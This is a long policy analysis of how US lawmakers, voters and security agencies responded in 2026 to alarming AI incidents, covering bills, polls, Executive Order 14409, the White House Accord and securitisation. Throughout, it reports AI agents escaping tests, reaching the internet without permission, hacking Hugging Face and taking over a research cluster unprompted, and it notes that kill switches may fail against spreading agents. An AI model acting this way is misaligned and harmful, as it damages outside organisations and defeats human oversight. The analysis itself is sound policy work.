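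Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on ways to supervise very capable systems, also agreed, writing in a personal capacity. According to TheWrap, he said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that companies carried on because of commercial interest and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He tied the warning to the summer's events, mentioning the AI systems that had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies and linking to the July letter, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*.

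Little of this was new. Amodei had warned for years that a company might lose control of its AI, and Pachocki had said two days before Coxon's post that AI's abilities were advancing faster than researchers could reliably monitor them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, noted similar warnings from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a few days earlier. But executives usually mix such warnings with promises about the technology, and Coxon had no product to promote. He also wrote plainly about death, seven weeks after people had learned that AI agents could break into a company without being told to.

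### Congress in September

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, said Congress needed to hold a special session on AI.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already had a bill that would require AI developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems, so that a person can shut them down. Even its sponsors differed in tone, with Lieu pressing for the bill while Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

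A kill switch would address only part of what went wrong in July, because OpenAI did not know for nearly two weeks that there was anything to switch off. In an interview that The Irish Times quoted, Coxon said a switch would probably work on many systems for now, as long as they stayed in one physical place, though a large data centre would need a lot of switches. He said it might not work on a swarm of agents that had already spread by hacking other machines.

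Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had also privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of happening, but some members feared that the committee would take work away from existing ones. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had not decided whether to pursue it.

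Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. On 16 September he sent members home a day early. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, doubted that his colleagues could deal with AI at all, because "a lot of 'em can't even spell it". The attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the Democrats' alarm an attempt to influence the midterms. Vice President JD Vance said that companies that thought they had built a Frankenstein should stop, and President Donald Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

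Opinion did not divide neatly by party. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both attacked the technology companies' owners at the same conference. Sanders was preparing a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Several Democrats, however, were content to leave the matter until 2027, when they hoped to have a majority. A senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn about AI.

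### The proposals by December

By early December, several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some of them bipartisan, but there was no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The leading proposals would:

- set federal safety standards for AI systems
- require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models
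- make developers report incidents
- impose transparency rules on high-risk models
- require some companies to keep a kill switch for use after a breach

Independent evaluation and incident reporting are most directly relevant to OpenAI's failures. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack within a day of tracing it to its own agents, so a duty to report the attack might have changed little. But in May its staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. A law that required companies to report such near misses, and not only completed break-ins, could have brought in outsiders before the attack.

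Two disputes could prevent any bill from passing. Members of Congress disagree about whether federal rules should override state rules. If they do, a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws. Members also have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee on AI.

Trump's veto is a further obstacle. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats might align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. The framework asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. A bill limited to these goals might win Trump's signature, but it would not address agents that break into companies. Daniels also doubted that Democrats could match the framework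 and still convince voters that they had dealt with all of the voters' concerns.

### What the polls measured

Supporters of regulation often argue that the public already agrees with them. The latest large survey was a September poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In it, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

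Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours and wants the government to slow the AI race, says that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He also says that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He names no source for either claim.

Wiblin's first figure, 67%, is plausible but matches no obvious poll. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has the same 2% for "too slowly" but 63% for "too quickly". YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and 65% about three weeks later. Wiblin's figure falls within the range of these results, but checking it further would require the poll's date and question.

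The second figure almost certainly comes from Gallup. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the interviews to 25 April to 5 May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. The question also combined safety with data security, so people worried only about their personal information had reason to agree. Wiblin left out the date and the words "and data security".

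Other pollsters asked people to choose between caution and speed. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries such as China. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covered an older survey that YouGov ran for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution.

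| Poll | Date | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (Axios) | 18–21 July 2023; 1,001 people | Slowing AI development or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | April–May 2025; US adults | Keeping rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it quickly with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
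| Fox News (Balara) | Published December 2025; registered voters | Careful development or rapid advancement | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; US adults | "Too quickly", "too slowly", "at about the right pace", "not sure" | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026; US adults | Too quickly, too slowly or about the right pace | 65% too quickly, 1% too slowly, 22% right pace |
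| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | September 2026; US adults | "Too fast", "too slow" or "about right" | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

In all these surveys, a large majority wants AI to develop more slowly or more carefully. The results show no sign that the summer's events created that majority. The September result is close to what Pew and YouGov had found before July, and nearly three-quarters of respondents in the 2023 poll already wanted to slow down.

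Two repeated surveys differ on whether the public has become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. That was little changed from 50% a year earlier. But in a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly four in ten adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, according to Semafor. The Pew interviews ended before the Hugging Face attack, so they cannot measure its effect.

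Wiblin also says that Democrats and Republicans feel roughly the same about AI. A YouGov poll from around the start of June supports him: 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In a September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans shared that concern. Some Republicans may have followed Trump, who spent that month dismissing the alarm. The pollsters may also have reached different people or asked different questions, and two surveys are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

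Support for regulation crosses party lines more clearly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 65% answered "too little", as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The center did not specify in the question what the rules would be for.

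### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

People who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about human extinction, losing their job or a data centre being built nearby. The AP-NORC poll came closest to separating these worries. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. About half did so for technological innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

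The low score for competition with China is awkward for Trump, who has made that competition his main reason not to slow down. But AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of each goal separately, so the answers do not show which goal a person would give up for another. "Human control" is also vague. It could mean preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone, or ensuring that a person rather than a program decides on a loan.

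Interviews accompanying the poll show how these worries mix. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he had no control over where AI was going. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, wanted regulation mainly to protect children and privacy.

Most people polled expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and these answers are easier to interpret. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of American jobs, and 65% said decrease. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs. Gallup and Bentley found that nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade and 6% expected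 more. Majorities in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also worried about their personal information.

When pollsters ask, many people accept that AI could cause human extinction. In the 2023 YouGov survey, about three in four Democrats and Republicans agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% thought it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. But people can easily agree that something "could eventually" happen, and their answers don't show how likely they think it is or whether it would affect their vote. The Irish Times doubted that a swarm of hacking agents could frighten a public preoccupied with the price of fuel and food.

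A better survey would make people choose, for example, between a law that limits the most advanced models and one that protects workers or caps electricity bills. Pollsters could also ask what worries people about AI before offering any answers. If few mentioned extinction or loss of control, the large majorities for slowing down would be poor evidence of support for the measures that Coxon and his colleagues want.

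### The November midterms

The Associated Press reports that Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January 2027. According to Wiblin, they will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

He also estimates that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth most significant driver" of the vote against the Republicans. He cites no exit poll or other study of voters, so this is an advocate's guess, though a fairly restrained one. He reasons that government policy on AI was far from what voters told pollsters they wanted. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which offers some support. But people who already disliked Trump may disapprove of his record on almost anything.

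Voters who were angry about AI also had no obvious party to reward. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. By September, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. These figures make a large effect on voting less likely, but they do not rule out a smaller one, because voters can punish the party in power without trusting its opponents.

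Data centres made AI a local issue and featured prominently in major races. A candidate could gain votes by opposing one over electricity prices, water or noise without mentioning loss of control over AI. To find out whether AI changed votes, researchers would need to ask voters their reasons and compare places where candidates fought over data centres with similar places where they did not. Even if disputes over data centres clearly affected votes, that would be weak evidence of public concern about catastrophe.

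On Wiblin's count, the result means that a bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, the Senate's main means of delay. He thinks this is probably possible, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action on AI. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many unless another incident shocked people at least as much as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did.

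Others are more hopeful. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws had created "real dealmaking potential". In the first week of December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development. The campaign, which costs at least a million dollars, is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

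Some steps don't need a large majority. Democrats could put money for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, into spending bills that Trump would find hard to veto. They could also hold hearings without his signature and question company staff under oath. Wiblin would start the hearings with the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which outside investigators could not check.

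## How United States security policy took in the risk

While Congress argued over its bills, the White House made policy on AI risk through executive orders, a voluntary accord and a task force. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it cannot put new duties on a private company unless a law already gives the president that power. Most of what the administration wanted from AI developers therefore depended on their consent, as it had under Biden, but different officials now sought it. The Commerce Department led the testing of models in 2025, and by late 2026 officials who deal with intelligence, cyber defence and war had the main roles.

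### The Action Plan and the March framework

Trump published his AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. It opens with a quotation from him, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Much of the plan was about removing regulations and building data centres. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes security measures against foreign adversaries: export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening.

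In June, Lutnick had given CAISI the leading role in testing models. The plan confirmed that role and added nuclear weapons to the risks CAISI would look for. CAISI would also check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and work with the national security agencies to build security tests and keep them up to date.

One recommendation came close to addressing the problem of control. It acknowledged that researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a research programme with CAISI on understanding and controlling AI systems. The stated reason was that the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

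All of these were recommendations and had no force until an agency acted on them or Congress funded them. In January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help decide what to put into law, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

The legislative framework of March 2026 was a list of requests to Congress. It was not binding and did not address catastrophic risk. It grew out of a campaign against state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what he saw as a costly patchwork of state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order among his achievements. In January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge such laws in court.

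By the end of March, the administration had a plan for testing dangerous models and a small agency to carry it out, but it could not make companies take part.

### From Mythos to the June ban

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April changed the argument inside the administration, partly because the warnings now came from businesses. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that large companies with early access told officials the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Even David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI czar, who dismissed most talk of AI danger as hypothetical, conceded that these cyber risks were "more on the real side".

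Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as the Food and Drug Administration requires of drug companies. Industry representatives objected even to a longer government review, arguing that it would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Politico published a leaked draft of an order on 22 May. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

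Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but had criticisms.

Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. Officials feared both models could help attackers. They banned Mythos in response to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in models anyone could already download. They lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

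The ban is hard to reconcile with the order, in which Trump had just disclaimed any power to license AI models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say the legal authority for this kind of intervention is contested and the standards are unknown. They also suggest that a company's good relations with the government may matter as much as its safety measures. They base this on reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and officials. The ban still gave developers a reason to cooperate with a formally voluntary process.

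### Executive Order 14409

The order's three working parts cover defending computer systems, reviewing new models and prosecuting criminals. It sets deadlines of 30 or 60 days for most tasks. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Task | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cyber defence of national security systems first | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
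| Do the same for military systems | Secretary of War | 2 July |
| Issue directives on the defence of civilian federal systems, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools | Homeland Security, through its cyber agency, CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates repairs | Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | 2 July |
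| Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
| Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for review | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary review process with developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |

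These duties bind the agencies, and CISA's directives bind the civilian agencies that receive them, but industry and critical infrastructure operators join the clearinghouse voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The clearinghouse reflects both views. If a model can find thousands of flaws, the government wants Americans to repair them before anyone else finds them, and a shared list keeps defenders from scanning the same code twice.

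The review process depends on a new category, the "covered frontier model", which is a model whose cyber abilities exceed the classified threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Anthropic had chosen its partners largely on its own when it set up Project Glasswing.

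Developers may decline all of this. Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But officials can still use powers they hold under other laws, which may be how Trump could sign the order and still approve a ban within two weeks.

The order also shifted power from the Commerce Department to the intelligence agencies. Both had a claim to the work. Commerce had CAISI, with its AI specialists and agreements with developers, and the Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of testing. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secrets, knew more about real attacks. Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA, but need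 not consult Commerce. Commerce only advises on the design of the process, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

CAISI can still do technical work, because the order requires the lead agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate". Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to do much more. They call it the government's "deepest repository of AI expertise" and want voluntary reviews to start there, partly because it has better relations with the companies. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary under Biden, so his preference for a Commerce agency is unsurprising, but nobody disputes that most other agencies lack such expertise.

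In the section on crime, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to cases in which people use AI to break into computers or commit fraud. The priority covers the use of AI agents to take data unlawfully. The section creates no new offence and relies on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

The deadlines passed during the summer. The government can share its assessments with developers, but the NSA sets the threshold through a classified process, so the public cannot readily judge whether it is too high or too low.

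### The White House Accord

Five weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI's AI agents began attacking outsiders without instructions, a risk the order does not address. The administration responded on 29 September, when Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

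On its single page, each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

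In the first promise, the companies commit to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is the clearest reference to loss of control in any of the administration's documents. The promise also covers training, when much of OpenAI's trouble began, whereas the June order deals with models nearing release.

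The accord is not legally enforceable, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

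The Accord's design resembles the rules for company accounts. American listed companies must keep internal controls over their finances, hire an outside auditor and have an independent audit committee on the board. Those rules work partly because they are law, auditors follow common standards and a public body inspects them. The Accord has no equivalent to these supports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and help write the standards for the audit. The four promises also do not require anyone to tell the government when a control fails.

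Even so, a working version might have changed what happened in July. An internal team with the power to stop a test, and a board committee expecting its report, would have had several weeks to act on the warnings that OpenAI missed. Much would have depended on whether the company gave that team enough authority to delay research.

The companies set their first deadlines under the Accord on 3 December, when administration officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now runs xAI's business. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*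 (2026). As of 4 December, the first deadline was four weeks away.

### A new name and a new task force

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, on the term "Super Intelligence", within hours of the lunch. The order binds agencies more firmly than the Accord binds developers. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must use the new term in letters, reports and websites, and may not "acknowledge" the old one where the order applies. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, at a time when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails.

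For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same definition that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition for Congress to enact. If Congress defined the term to include ordinary AI, senators who wanted to restrict superintelligence in the researchers' sense would have to find another word for it or write the distinction into every bill.

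Officials adopted the new vocabulary quickly. In October, the Marine Corps told its personnel to use it, and on 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, giving it a new logo and web address. The office's programmes continued as before. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps guidance left the rules on security, privacy and responsible use unchanged.

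The Super Intelligence Force could affect policy more. Trump presented it as the next step after the Accord. Its head, Clayton, coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, as director of national intelligence, but he is a lawyer by training and had held that post only since August. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later prosecuted terrorism and espionage cases in New York. His experience at the commission, which polices company accounts, may help him judge the Accord's audits.

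The other leaders Trump named are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them works for Commerce. Fortune reported that Clayton's group must also consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter of Clayton's group calls for a review of the risks of AI and of how the government currently learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The group will then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". It can therefore propose better use of the powers that agencies already have, but a new duty on companies to report incidents would probably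 need Congress. Its report is due about 1 February 2027, and until then its main work is coordination.

The Justice Department has since set up a counterpart task force, through a memorandum dated 13 October and published on 5 November. According to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by Bracewell, a law firm that advises companies, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, set enforcement priorities and deal with Clayton's group for the department. It also takes over the work of the January task force on state laws, so one unit now handles both the prosecution of AI crime and the department's lawsuits over AI. The memorandum names the threats as foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or "other unlawful conduct".

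### How far the United States securitised AI

Securitisation means moving decisions on a subject from ordinary politics and commerce to national-security institutions. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of international relations developed the idea in the 1990s. They argued that a problem becomes a security matter when someone in authority persuades the public, or another audience that matters, that it threatens survival. The government can then take measures that people would normally resist, such as secret decisions or emergency bans.

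American policy now treats AI partly as a security risk. Security officials hold the central posts in AI policy, the NSA evaluates models with a classified test, and in June the administration used something close to an emergency power. But Trump refused to create a licensing system and left private companies to build and sell the technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the administration governs AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and government purchasing, rather than through a system of regulation.

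Trump and Clayton also describe the threat differently from the researchers who warn of extinction. Trump's officials worry that an enemy will attack American networks or that China will take the lead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal. On that view, a more powerful American model helps defend the country, while someone who fears loss of control could see the same model as the threat. The government could therefore respond to much of the alarm about Mythos through security policy without accepting the main claim of people like Coxon.

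### Which dangers suit a security agency

The agencies are best suited to dealing with the risk of cyberattack. The NSA and CISA already study how attackers work, and they know of flaws they cannot discuss in public. Repairs can also take effect quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used Mythos privately to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks' notice, so a review of up to 30 days makes sense for this risk.

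It makes less sense for biological weapons, because a month's warning would not give anyone time to develop a vaccine, stockpile protective equipment or set up checks on orders of synthetic DNA. The security agencies do have relevant knowledge, much of it secret, and it would be reckless to publish a test that shows how a model helps to make a pathogen. The June order also has a gap here, because the NSA's threshold measures only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a virus would not count as a covered frontier model. The companies promise in the Accord to monitor for that danger themselves.

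Theft of model weights is a familiar problem for counterintelligence because it involves spies, bribed insiders and hackers working for foreign states. Trump made protection against theft by adversaries part of the June order's policy, and any government access to a model comes with rules on confidentiality and insiders. Intelligence agencies are also used to tracking what foreign rivals can do, and CAISI does a civilian version of this work when it tests Chinese models.

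Loss of control is harder for intelligence agencies to deal with because they look for people with hostile intentions, and it may involve none. The attack on Hugging Face came from an American company that did not know it was happening. Tests of cyber ability measure what a model can do when asked, but not whether it will do it unasked, which Britain's AISI tried to measure in its two experiments. The voluntary review would also have missed most of the July agents, even if it had been running by then, because it begins when a developer plans to give a model to outsiders, and most of those agents ran on an internal research model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally.

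Prosecutors would struggle with such a case too, because the main federal hacking law generally covers only people who break into a computer knowingly or intentionally. A developer that designed a test badly and ignored an alert may have been careless without committing that crime.

Regulators and accident investigators normally handle mistakes by domestic companies. After a plane crash, investigators publish what went wrong so that every airline can learn from it. An intelligence agency has good reasons to keep its findings secret, but secrecy would stop other developers from learning why OpenAI's agents cooperated or how its staff misread the warnings. Clayton's review of incident reporting addresses this problem most directly, and Ferguson, a civilian regulator, sits on the group. The review's usefulness will depend on whether it proposes sharing reports widely or keeping them inside the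 government.

The agencies are least suited to dealing with the danger that AI gives too much power to a few people, because they would be among those few. Under the June order, officials can help choose which companies receive the strongest models first. They have good reason to favour hospitals and banks that need to repair their software. But early access is also commercially valuable, and a government could use it to reward allies. Secret testing makes such favouritism harder to detect, and companies that depend on official goodwill have little reason to complain.

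### What the security route gains and costs

The best argument for using security agencies in 2026 was speed. Trump signed the June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, while Congress had agreed on nothing by December. The agencies already had secure buildings, cleared staff and working relations with the operators of power grids and banks. Calling the risk a security matter also won over people who dismissed "AI safety". Sacks could accept a hacking risk without accepting anything he considered left-wing social policy, and Trump could sign an order of his own after cancelling Biden's.

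Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that the government needs some power to act, but think security agencies will use it badly if civilian agencies remain weak. In their view, security agencies prefer secrecy and central control, adapt slowly to commercial technology and have little experience regulating American companies. They expect this to cause problems first with open-weight models. Attackers can strip out these models' safeguards, so officials with no agreed way to test a model may simply ban it.

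They also think improvised bans could lead companies to hide problems. The government reacted to Mythos because Anthropic announced what the model could do. A company that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model, and remembers the June ban, might keep quiet, since no federal rule requires it to report the finding. A duty to report would weaken the incentive to hide problems, although it would involve the compulsion that Trump has resisted.

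The effect of moving the work to security agencies on international rivalry is less certain. These agencies judge a technology partly by what it would do for an opponent, so they tend to think restraint at home helps the other side. They also want to use the technology themselves. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said when his office took its new name that its mission was "decisive military superiority across every domain". An institution with that aim will find it harder to recommend slowing down, even if its own tests are worrying. Still, the move cannot have created the rivalry, because the race with China was the centre of American AI policy before Mythos, and the Commerce Department promoted it as keenly as the Pentagon does now.

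CAISI offers a way to keep some of the advantages with fewer drawbacks. It could run tests with the NSA's help, publish what is safe and leave the secret parts to the agencies that need them, roughly as the Action Plan proposed in 2025. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want it to hire more people and develop tests for open-weight models before the next crisis. Congress would have to provide the money, and the president would have to give the civilian agency a larger role than he did in June.

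## Why governments acted: a comparison of explanations

Legislators passed several important measures before the alarming AI incidents of 2026, so those measures were not responses to them. There are five competing explanations for the other measures: new evidence of what AI can do, dramatic incidents, testimony from company insiders, pressure from voters, and the interests of companies and security agencies. The explanation matters because a policy that depends on incidents may lapse when news coverage declines, while one that depends on test results should last as long as the results stay worrying.

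### How a subject reaches a government

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials take up some problems and ignore others. He described three largely independent streams. In one, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In another, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, lobbying and the public mood. A new law becomes likely when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Some windows open on a schedule, as with a yearly budget, and others open after a crisis. Most close quickly, so whoever has a proposal ready has an advantage. Wiblin likewise urges campaigners to draft AI laws now, before the next shock.

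Thomas Birkland studied the crises themselves in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials or companies to play it down. Oil spills are a good example. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The spill ended the deadlock, but much of the law came from existing proposals.

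The Hugging Face attack fits Birkland's definition well. Mythos Preview is a borderline case, because Anthropic announced a dangerous ability before it had harmed anyone, and some large companies had warned officials privately. It is closer to what Kingdon called an indicator, a measurement from which officials learn that a condition is getting worse.

### What each explanation predicts

If governments acted because of evidence about what AI could do, we would expect them to have acted within weeks of a striking test result, and to have addressed the ability tested. A finding about hacking, for example, would have led to stronger computer defences and more tests of hacking. Governments with their own expert testers would have acted early.

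If incidents drove governments to act, governments would have done little before July 2026 and a good deal soon afterwards. Their new measures would also address what went wrong at OpenAI, by requiring companies to report incidents and to allow outside checks on what they do with unreleased models.

If insiders' testimony explains why governments acted, we would expect a burst of activity after the employees' letter of 28 July or Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. We would also expect politicians to adopt the insiders' particular fear, that AI research will speed up until people can no longer follow it.

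If governments were responding to voters, we would expect them to act when opinion shifted or an election was near, and to address jobs, children and electricity bills as much as catastrophe. The polls had hardly moved in three years, so this explains the timing poorly. But a large, steady majority can make it politically safe for a politician to act for other reasons.

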